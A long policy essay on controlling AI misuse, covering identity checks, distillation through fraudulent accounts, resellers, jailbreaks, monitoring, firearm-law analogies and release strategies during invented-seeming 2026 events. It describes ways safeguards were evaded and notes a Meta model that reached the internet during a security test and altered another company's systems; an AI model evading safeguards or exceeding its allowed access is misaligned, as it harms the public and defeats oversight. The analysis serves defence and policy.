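Anthropic says people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and startups. It has since strengthened verification for all three. These routes are meant to help people who may not have the backing of a large company, and stricter checks will probably exclude some legitimate applicants as well as impostors.

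Anthropic identified the distillation campaigns partly from their volume. A single request for careful data analysis, with the reasoning written out, looked harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, looked suspicious. Checking volume helps detect distillation because distillation needs many answers. It would be much less likely to reveal someone who wanted a few answers about a pathogen.

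Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign's accounts had millions of exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic does not say when the campaigns began, so it is unclear how long they ran before being detected.

Stout reports a second accusation, made in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. He also alleged that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand and a platform designed to avoid detection. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

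Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot released K3. If Kratsios meant that version, the copying must have been very fast, and it probably contributed mainly to the later stages of K3's training. Sanctions could punish Moonshot but could not recall the weights after people had downloaded them.

Stout sees the alleged copying as a failure to secure a hosted service, and he thinks the provider is best placed to fix it. He adds that people also use fraudulent accounts for everyday access, so shutting down the large copying operations would not end the trade in those accounts.

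These cases are good evidence that ordinary sign-up checks fail against well-funded organisations, but weaker evidence that strict vetting does. The proof Anthropic requires for Red Team Access would be hard to fake 20,000 times. But an attacker who wants help with a single break-in needs only one approval, and could get it by deceiving or recruiting someone at an approved firm.

AI may also make false identities easier to use. UK AISI tests whether models have the skills to copy themselves onto new computers, including by asking them to pass simplified versions of the know-your-customer checks that financial services require. Across 11 of these tests, the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. The figure covers several skills, so it doesn't show how often a model passed the identity checks.

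### Who gets through, and who finds out

Refusals mainly stop people who lack the skill or patience to get around them. Checks on users can stop a skilled attacker who has no suitable credentials. For example, a hacker working alone might get around a refusal in an afternoon but have no chance of qualifying for Red Team Access. A well-funded organisation is much harder to stop with either method because it can hire experts and buy access through resellers.

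The effort that different kinds of evasion take is hard to compare. UK AISI's testers took from minutes to several hours to break the safeguards of hosted models. Fraudulent accounts appear to be cheap for people who run them in bulk. The 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's report averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which suggests that resellers could afford to lose them. A convincing fake security firm would cost much more to create, and its operators would lose more if Anthropic closed its account.

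A jailbreak spreads more easily than a false identity. Its inventor can publish it and let thousands of novices use it until the provider fixes the flaw, while a false identity normally opens only one account. Resellers weaken this advantage of vetting by sharing accounts they opened under invented names, so the provider doesn't know who is using the model.

Distillation can turn a failed check on users into a lasting loss of control. Once a company has trained a copy and published the weights, closing its accounts does not affect people who have already downloaded the model. The original model's refusals still help somewhat, because a copier cannot directly collect answers that the model declines to give. But Anthropic says the abilities the three companies targeted included coding and using software tools, which most customers have good reasons to want. Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1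 Pro suggests that much of a model's hacking skill comes with its general programming skill.

Providers can detect evasion only when people use the model through them. On a hosted model, failed jailbreak attempts can trigger warnings, and successful ones may leave a record. The developer gets no warning when someone removes the refusals from a downloaded copy. An impostor in a vetting program can also go unnoticed for a long time if their requests fit the job they listed on the application.

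For hosted models, checking identities can make jailbreaking harder. Suppose a provider closes an account after an hour of suspicious requests, and an attacker needs seven hours to find a jailbreak. If accounts are anonymous, signing up seven times is a minor nuisance. If every account requires a document check, the attacker needs seven usable identities and risks being traced through each one. This works only if the provider notices the attempts within the hour, and it gives no protection if a published jailbreak works on the first request.

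## How far does the firearm evidence apply to AI?

The firearm evidence is a good guide to how people will get around rules on AI, but a poor guide to how much harm those rules will prevent. Straw purchases, redesigned rifles and ghost guns all have close counterparts in AI. But how much effect a gun law has depends on local conditions, such as how many other guns a buyer can find, and these conditions have no fixed equivalent for AI models.

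### Who has compared AI with guns

People on both sides of the gun debate compare AI to firearms. *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project* (2018) asked whether people should need a licence to own a computer, as they might for a firearm, because any teenager could run a dangerous AI program on one. In *Should We Treat Open-Source AI Like Digital Firearms?*, Lee (2025) proposes regulating the models instead, through national licences for using models above a safety threshold and filtered access through an interface in place of downloads. He concedes that authorities can track guns and revoke permission to own them, but nobody can retract a published model.

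Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has argued that spreading advanced AI widely would create a safe balance of power. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute likens this to giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth very big guns and hoping that the good people outshoot the bad. Knighton (2026), in *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere*, replies that gun death statistics leave out defensive uses, which he puts at between 500,000 and a couple of million a year. That range is too wide to support any conclusion about guns, but the objection is fair, because a count of AI-assisted attacks would also leave out the software flaws that defenders repaired with the same models.

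*AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, by the gun-rights group Open Source Defense, opposes controls on both technologies. It argues that the constitutional right to bear arms rests on the idea that many people should have dangerous technology, and that this idea is a better defence of AI than the usual appeal to free speech. Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* objects to controls on practical grounds. It concedes that authorities could find a large data centre about as easily as a large illegal gun factory, but argues that computing will eventually be cheap enough to do in a basement, as gun-making already is with 3D printers. The article is mainly about AI escaping human control, but its reasoning is similar to Toner's argument about misuse.

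American courts may not treat AI and firearms alike. A ruling on AR-15s would not decide whether licensing AI models violates the First Amendment, which protects speech. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that a licensing scheme could survive a First Amendment challenge because its procedures would protect developers who felt wronged.

Comparing AI with another technology can be useful even where the two differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how scholars compare AI with nuclear technology, found that several uses of the analogy do not depend on the two being similar. For example, some scholars use it to work out which nuclear policies would fail for AI, and why.

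### Straw purchases and shared accounts

The AI counterpart of a straw purchaser is someone who passes an identity check and hands over the account. The Russian-language report *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) describes a viral Chinese post whose author said he had travelled 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle from Bali to Sumatra and offered villagers cash to pass Claude's identity check so that he could resell the accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed that any such deal went through, but a Hong Kong news outlet found advertisements for accounts registered to Indonesians, at 350 to 2,400 yuan (very roughly $50 to $340), with no guarantee against a later ban.

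This is very close to a straw purchase. The check correctly identifies a real person, but someone else uses the model, so better detection of forged documents would not help. Persona, which handles identity checks for Claude and OpenAI, analysed more than 27 million selfies that its systems had rejected as fraudulent in the first half of 2026, across many industries. About three-quarters of the attempts involved no AI-generated images. Because the figures cover only rejected selfies, they exclude any hired villager whose selfie passed.

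However, an American straw purchaser risks prison and must return to the dealer for each batch of guns. A villager in Sumatra who opens an AI account for others has little to fear from American law, and several customers can share that account. But the provider can close the account as soon as it notices something wrong, whereas a dealer cannot disable a gun after selling it.

### Private sales and resellers

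AI resellers leave a gap in user vetting like the one private sales leave in gun background checks. Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, whose makers ban their use in China. The resellers advertise openly and forward each customer's requests through accounts registered abroad. The building has roughly 30 tenants, according to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, so about a fifth of them resell access.

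Qian (2026) concludes that identity checks, monitoring and suspensions are much less effective when users reach a provider's model through a reseller. Most of a reseller's customers want cheap help with ordinary work, but an attacker could hide among them.

Private gun sales without a background check are often legal, whereas these resellers already break the providers' rules. A new rule requiring checks would therefore add little without enforcement, just as some state laws on private gun sales changed little because sellers ignored them. Gun buyers can also see what they are getting, but *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that many of the resold services it audited delivered a different model from the one they advertised. An attacker who pays for the best model may get a less capable one, though its safeguards may also be weaker.

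### Redesigned rifles and renamed capabilities

Gun makers got around the 1994 assault weapon ban by leaving off a listed feature. An AI developer could similarly avoid a rule that depends on something other than what a model can do. For example, the federal government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would have placed that version outside the review.

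This exemption favours the riskier form of release, whereas a rifle without its flash suppressor was about as dangerous as before.

A developer could also rename the capability. Most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement in hacking remained after its hacking material was removed, so a rule against "hacking models" might miss an equally dangerous model sold for programming. A rule based on tests of what a model can do would cover both.

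Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, rather than regulating particular models or their uses. Under this approach, a company could not escape the rule by redesigning its product. But the rule would miss small developers, including those who make biological models that can be dangerous even when fairly small.

### Ghost guns and open-weight models

Ghost guns and open-weight models both reach unvetted users and are hard to trace afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that current governance is not equipped for models that cannot be recalled once released.

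MacCarthy nevertheless thinks a government could enforce a ban on open models that fail a safety assessment. He compares the usual objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that governments have banned guns anyway and made the public safer. The US could enforce a ban against websites that distribute weights and cloud companies whose servers run the models. Outlawed models would remain available mainly on criminal parts of the internet, which ordinary companies would want to avoid.

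ATF's rule on ghost guns also targeted sellers. But a kit company has to manufacture and ship every kit, while anyone who has downloaded a model can share it at almost no cost. A ban would also discourage ordinary companies, which are not the main worry. MacCarthy's plan would work best against people who need help finding or running a model, and he accepts that dealing with foreign companies and servers would require international cooperation, especially with China.

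Cloud companies could check the customers who rent their servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares them with banks, which can screen customers because regulated transactions pass through them. The comparison doesn't hold for people who run models on their own hardware, because no intermediary is involved. The largest open models need expensive servers, so checking renters will remain useful for a while, but it gives no protection against misuse of small models.

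### What a provider can do after the "sale"

Unlike a gun dealer, the provider of a hosted model can watch what customers do and withdraw their access. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection systems flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it. Eight months later, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had not told the police about the account, and its chief executive later apologised for that (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

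The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, because she used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after police had named her (paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026)). Stronger identity checks might have stopped her from evading the ban, though it is not clear that ChatGPT helped her carry out the attack. A coroner's inquest will examine the role of AI and how she obtained the weapons (JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026)).

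The case is evidence that a provider can notice a dangerous customer months in advance, but that noticing achieves little unless the ban keeps the customer out and someone passes on the warning.

Unlike guns, hosted models are vulnerable to being copied through use, because competitors can train their own models on the answers. In June 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest such copying campaign yet known (Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*).

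### A tool with many more uses

Guns have few uses, mainly hunting, sport, self-defence and crime, and most of these remain possible after a ban on one type of rifle. A general AI model writes software, explains homework and helps design drugs. Limiting it can therefore do much more damage to legitimate work, and that damage would not appear in a study that counts only deaths.

Even a limit on gun-related answers is hard to confine to people who would misuse them. Knighton's *Gun Control Groups Want to Decide What AI Can Tell You* (2026) objects to Everytown's campaign to get AI companies to restrict information about firearms, because gun owners would lose access to it too.

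The closest thing in gun policy to an AI safeguard is a limit on what 3D printers can make. Townhall describes proposals in California and New York that would require printers to recognise and refuse to produce weapon parts, with AI programs reviewing the files. Such a printer, like a chatbot, could check the request but not the purpose behind it. Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law blog, discusses a similar mandate for guns themselves and whether preventing plainly illegal use would interfere with human agency. Many hosted AI models already prevent some uses by refusing requests. Refusal is harder to build into a rifle because it receives no written request that could be checked.

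### Too few disasters to count

Public mass shootings happen only a few times a year, and researchers still can't say with confidence whether the 1994 ban reduced them. AI-assisted disasters should be much rarer. Suppose one would happen every 20 years on average, and a new rule halves that rate. The chance of having no disasters in ten years would be about 61% without the rule and 78% with it. A decade with no disasters would therefore be weak evidence that the rule had worked.

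Finding a comparison group would also be hard. Researchers could compare Connecticut with states that had no permit law, but people in many countries use the same few AI models, and stolen or copied capabilities spread easily across borders. The models change every few months, so a ten-year average would cover many generations.

AI researchers have some advantages over firearm researchers. They can test a safeguard by attacking it before release. A provider could also introduce a new identity check for a random half of its new accounts and compare how much fraud it detects in each half. Fraud is common enough for such an experiment, but the results might not apply to a would-be bioterrorist, who behaves differently from a fraudster and has different reasons for evading the check.

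### Which firearm findings survive

The lesson about definitions applies best to AI because it doesn't depend on anything physical. Like a limit on magazine size, a rule about AI should describe something closely tied to the harm. For AI, that is what a model can do, as far as anyone can test it.

Copies that predate a ban are also a problem for AI, and a worse one than for firearms. Everyone who wanted an exempted magazine had to find one, but a single saved copy of an open-weight model can be duplicated for anyone who wants it. If a government announced a ban in advance, it could expect a rush of downloads, like the rush to buy rifles in Massachusetts.

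The evidence for permits applies only partly to AI, and mainly to hosted models. A permit covers every lawful seller, but each AI company runs its own checks, so someone refused by one company can apply to another. Permits also involve the police and often fingerprints. A selfie check is closer to the weaker check at a gun counter, while company programs that ask for a professional record are closer to a permit. The finding that many attackers have clean records applies to all of these checks.

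Effect sizes from firearm studies do not carry over to AI, so the estimates for Connecticut's permit law are no basis for expecting a similar reduction in AI misuse. The inconclusive evidence on rifle bans also does not show that limits on AI fail. Those bans left very similar guns on sale. They are a fair comparison for a limit on one model when other models offer the same help, but not for a limit on a capability that no other model has.

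### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a hosted model has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. Each malicious user would get harmful help once if nothing stopped them. Vetting every user stops 60% of the malicious ones. A universal limit on the model removes 70% of the harmful help. Half of those blocked then find a substitute, such as another company's model.

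Under tiered access, everyone gets the limited model, and users who pass vetting get more. The 600 malicious users who fail vetting have only the limited model, which blocks 70% of their requests, and half of those blocked go elsewhere. The 400 who pass get full help.

| Method | Calculation | Cases averted if 50% find a substitute | Cases averted if 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting everyone | 1,000 × 0.6 × share without a substitute | 300 | 60 |
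| Universal limit | 1,000 × 0.7 × share without a substitute | 350 | 70 |
| Tiered access | 600 × 0.7 × share without a substitute | 210 | 42 |

Raising the substitution rate from 50% to 90% cuts every figure by four-fifths but doesn't change the ranking. The limit ranks above vetting only because the example assumes that the limit blocks 70% and vetting blocks 60%. If vetting stopped 75% of malicious users, it would avert 375 cases, more than the limit.

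The ranking can also change if the people stopped by vetting and the people blocked by the limit find substitutes at different rates. If half of those stopped by vetting find a substitute, the limit falls behind vetting once more than about 57% of those it blocks find one. Nobody knows which group would find a substitute more easily.

Tiered access comes last because it averts a case only when the attacker fails the vetting and is then blocked by the limit. The example is somewhat unfair to tiered access because it assumes that every attacker applies for more access. If only half applied, the other half would stay on the limited model and tiered access would avert 280 cases. It can never avert more than the universal limit, because at best it leaves every attacker with the same limited model.

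Substitution is probably easier with chatbots than with guns, since a person can try another chatbot within a minute. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) put the same request to four popular chatbots. Google's Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it started, and ChatGPT fell in between. For requests like that one, strict safeguards at one company may mostly move users to another. Substitution is harder when one model is far ahead of the others, as Mythos Preview was at writing exploits.

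### The base-rate problem

Only one in 10,000 users in the example is malicious, so even a small error rate means that almost everyone refused is honest. If vetting wrongly refuses 1% of honest users, it turns away about 100,000 of them along with the 600 attackers. About 333 honest people lose access to the model for each case averted.

The universal limit also burdens honest users. If 1% of them need the function it blocks, about 100,000 people lose it, or 286 for each case averted. Tiered access burdens far fewer. If only the people who need the function apply, and vetting wrongly refuses 1% of them, about 1,000 honest people go without it, or five for each case averted. If 90% of attackers find a substitute, all three figures per case averted are five times as high.

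Users who are refused access to an AI model may not be able to tell whether the refusal was a mistake or deliberate policy. Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, have said that Anthropic suspended their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

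The same arithmetic limits what a provider can do with its monitoring. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the 1,000 malicious users and only 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 malicious users and about 10,000 honest ones, so only one flagged person in 12 would be malicious. That error rate might be tolerable for closing accounts, but not for sending police to people's homes. Seek Your Sounds reports that OpenAI referred users to police only when there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, partly because an unexpected police visit can be distressing. A lower threshold might have led to a warning about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but also to many more visits to people who were planning nothing.

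This is less of a problem for gun background checks because they mostly look for recorded facts, such as a felony conviction. The records may be wrong or missing, but the examiner doesn't have to guess what the buyer intends.

### When one case can be catastrophic

The number of cases averted is a good measure for fraud, where averting twice as many does roughly twice as much good. If a single case could start a pandemic, the number that get through matters more. Suppose each remaining case has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. With no controls, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. At a 50% substitution rate, tiered access lowers it only to 55%, vetting to 50% and the universal limit to 48%.

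Combining the methods then matters more than choosing between them. If a developer refused the 600 attackers altogether and gave only the limited model to the 400 who passed, it would block 880 of the 1,000 cases. If half of the blocked attackers found a substitute, the chance of a catastrophe would still be 43%. If none did, it would be 11%. Strict controls on one model therefore reduce the risk much more when no other model offers the same dangerous help.

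The meaning of "70% of the harmful help" also becomes important. It could mean that 70% of attackers get nothing, or that every attacker gets 30% of what they asked for. For a catastrophic weapon, giving every attacker partial help might stop all of them if the missing part is essential, or almost none if they can find it in a textbook. Counting blocked requests would not show how many attackers were stopped.

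Zuckerberg exempted biological threats from his argument for spreading AI widely. Wroe takes this as a sign that the strategy is unreliable for other risks too, such as hacking. But it is consistent to accept more hacking in return for stronger defences while refusing to risk a pandemic, which nobody can undo.

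## Which control fits which kind of model release?

The way a developer releases a model determines which limits and checks it can use, and which mistakes it can still correct afterwards.

| Release | Limits on the model | Checks on users | What the developer can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner-only | Few or none | Strict, for each organisation | Any partner's access |
| Hosted, tiered access | Looser in higher tiers | Strict in higher tiers | Access, tiers and safeguards |
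| Hosted, uniform limits | The same for everyone | Usually just an account | Access and safeguards |
| Open weights | Only those built into the weights | None after release | Nothing that people have downloaded |

Under all four, the developer cannot take back an answer that a user has already received.

### Partner-only release

Anthropic chose this option for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that secure critical software so they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts the first group at about 50, while other reports put it at about 40. On June 2 Anthropic added another 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies.

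By then the partners had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview rated over a quarter of them as high-severity or critical. Anthropic checked 1,752 of those by hand and agreed that 90.6% were that serious. These counts don't show how many flaws the partners fixed before anyone else found them.

In August, Anthropic widened access mainly through tools that don't give users direct access to the model. It began running its code scanner on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and started working with security companies to build the model into their products. By October, security professionals could apply for direct access through the Cyber Verification Program.

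It took about six months before most professionals could apply. Open models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so an average head start would have been nearly over by then. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead, which probably gave defenders more time.

Resellers and impostors have little chance of joining a program with 200 named members. The remaining danger is that someone misuses or steals a real member's access. Justin Beals, who runs the security startup Strike Graph, told SiliconANGLE that approved organisations become high-value targets and should be checked continuously. Anthropic can cut off one compromised partner without disturbing the others if it notices the problem.

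Google has also used partner-only release. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model built to find and fix software flaws. On September 30, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, but withheld it from the public "for now", according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were a small group of testers who worked on cyber defence. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google would widen access once it considered the model robust enough.

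Google did so 13 days later, on October 13, when it began offering Argon to subscribers of its AI Pro and Ultra plans, as Oberoi (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*. A subscription shows only that a customer can pay, so Google could no longer rely on choosing who used the model. Thirteen days is enough to find and fix weaknesses in a model's safeguards, but most hospitals and power companies would need longer to repair their own systems.

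### Hosted models with tiered access

A developer that hosts a model can combine nearly every control. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes several that work together. The company trained the model to refuse prohibited hacking requests, and classifiers check its answers as it writes them. If a classifier detects a possible violation in a higher-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the user's other conversations, which helps distinguish a persistent attacker from a security tester who asked one alarming question.

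Tiered access best fits dual-use work that many honest people need, because a developer can refuse requests from the public while still helping approved experts. The evidence on evasion suggests keeping the top tier small, because wrongly approving someone does the most damage where the model refuses least. Developers can also correct mistakes by moving a capability to a higher tier or requiring stronger proof from people who already have access.

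Tools that return only a result, such as Anthropic's code scanner, work as an extra access tier between the public and approved experts. But an attacker could use such a tool to find flaws in someone else's code, so the provider still needs to know whose code it is scanning. That is hard to establish for open-source software because anyone can copy it.

### Hosted models with uniform limits

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, and anyone could use Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

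Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's hacking classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, a buffer that *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A user who gets slightly past the classifier with a trick usually reaches only material within the margin, and needs a much better trick to reach anything dangerous. A larger margin also blocks more harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

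Uniform limits suit a product with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom will never need the blocked functions. But anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. Anthropic therefore required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so it could study attacks and repair the safeguards. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, but Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

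The company has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. A developer could then fix minor jailbreaks while the model stays available, and save emergency measures for the worst ones.

### Open weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to do nearly all its work on preventing misuse before the release. It can filter the training data and test the model. It can also host the model for a while before letting anyone download it, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. During that period, the developer can still fix a problem or cancel the release.

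The tests should measure what the model can do without refusals or classifiers, and after retraining on dangerous material, because a competent attacker will use that version.

Honest users benefit from the permanence of a downloaded model, because no company can suspend it and a government order can't suddenly cut off a hospital that runs its own copy. Such a cutoff became a practical concern for Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

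### The June 2026 restrictions

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order in May that gave officials 90 days to review new AI models before release. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports that he withdrew it hours before the signing, after his former AI adviser David Sacks warned that it would slow innovation. On June 2 he signed a version with a 30-day review.

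The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* makes government review of models before release voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" from a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This period comes before the release to partners, although news reports often described it as 30 days before public release. The order also does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

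Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it temporarily suspended both models for everyone. Identity checks would have let American users keep access, but they would also have made it easier to exclude foreign nationals.

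The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested its own older models and some from other companies. Many could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

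Anthropic had a stake in that result, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If the administration wanted to beat China, he said, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

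On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, at the Trump administration's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the administration had to approve each customer. OpenAI accepted the restriction as a short-term step but objected to making it the default, because it kept the best tools from developers, defenders and partners abroad.

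Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that there were more than 100. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had much stronger limits than Mythos 5. That decision makes sense only if officials trusted the checks on Mythos users more than the limits on Fable.

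The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. On July 9, after an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the administration approved GPT-5.6 Sol for general release, as Quartz (2026) reported. Mythos 5 was still available only to a small group of American organisations.

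### Who should decide

A developer knows its model best and can act within hours, but it also has a financial interest in the outcome. Anthropic accepts that companies should not make the final decision. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and technically sound.

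The June directive did not meet that standard. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, objected that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Governments can also have conflicts of interest. While officials were reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol, the administration was discussing a possible ownership stake in OpenAI, as its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed.

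A third possibility is for the government to license independent evaluators to test models. They could see confidential details without running the company or answering to a politician, and the government could withdraw a careless evaluator's licence. But if developers choose and pay their evaluators, they can favour lenient ones, as companies sometimes do with auditors. Licensing reduces that problem only if the regulator checks the evaluators' work.

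Evaluators are better suited to measuring what a model can do than to deciding how much danger the public should accept. Legislators should set that limit, and a regulator should apply it, publish its reasons and allow appeals. The company would still need the power to suspend its own model immediately, since an attack could be over before the regulator met.

### What current laws and bills regulate

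The June executive order mainly concerns models, because whether the review applies depends on a test of the model. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which is a rule about users. The export directive also concerned users, but it selected them by nationality, which is poor evidence of intent.

State laws put more duties on developers. California's 2025 frontier AI law, for example, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but not to get permission before releasing a model. These laws may not last in their present form. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws.

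Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and agreed to rewrite it.

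That court test would regulate individual models, but it would be difficult to prove before release that a catastrophe is imminent. The test might work for a hosted model, which the developer could still withdraw when the evidence arrived. For open weights, the proof might come only after thousands of people had downloaded them.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The model's developer then has to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report incidents. The European Commission can require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Other parts of the Act ban certain uses and put duties on organisations that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring.

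Publishing the weights does not exempt a model with systemic risk from these duties, but a withdrawal order could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded. The computing threshold also misses small biology models that may be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Neither the AI Act nor California's law specifically requires developers to identify their customers, so user vetting remains largely voluntary.

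### Matching strictness to severity and irreversibility

One widely proposed rule is that controls should become stricter as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse. "Irreversible" can describe the release, as with published weights, or the harm, as with a pandemic. A simple formula shows why the two have different effects:

Added harm = extra misuses per month × average harm per misuse × months until someone can stop them

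Suppose a new model would lead to two frauds a month that would not have happened with existing models, each costing $1 million. The loss is $2 million if the developer hosts the model and stops the frauds after one month, but $48 million if it publishes the weights and the frauds continue for two years. The same capability therefore justifies much stricter testing before an open release than before a hosted one.

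Developers can withdraw a hosted model after someone misuses it, but this helps less when the first misuse could be catastrophic. Such a model therefore needs strict limits before release. Developers must also consider what people lose from a restriction, because it can do irreversible harm too, such as deaths from a delayed treatment.

If Anthropic and Stamos were right about the reported jailbreak, the rule would not have supported suspending Fable 5, because Anthropic could fix or withdraw the model at any time and attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Officials might reply that they couldn't be sure of this on June 12, and that a short suspension is also reversible. That would justify a pause while experts checked the report, but two weeks was a long time to withhold a product over a demonstration that older public models could reproduce.

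### A cyber model and a biology model

Under the rule, a model that is exceptionally good at hacking would go to defenders first and then to other vetted users in tiers, while the public version keeps refusing to write attacks. This is because many of the harms are repairable and defenders benefit from the same skill. Open models will probably match it within months, so the partner-only period should have a planned end. If that period lasts too long, smaller defenders will lack the model while attackers get a similar one elsewhere.

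An attack on a power grid or hospital can kill people, and nobody can make stolen medical records private again. The developer should keep tools for attacking these systems in the highest tier. It should publish weights only when the model adds little to what attackers can already download, or after defenders have had time to fix the most serious flaws.

For a model that could help a novice cause a pandemic, the developer should block weaponisation for everyone, including vetted users, and open the less dangerous dual-use work only to approved institutions. Widening access after a few months would make less sense than it would for a model that could help with hacking, because a new virus has no equivalent of a software patch that protects everyone.

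Publishing that model's weights would be very hard to justify unless tests showed that even a retrained copy added little to what an attacker could already do. Filtering the training data would not be enough, since a competent team could restore the missing knowledge. Reliable checks on DNA orders and laboratory materials would lower the danger, and developers could then safely relax some of the model's limits.

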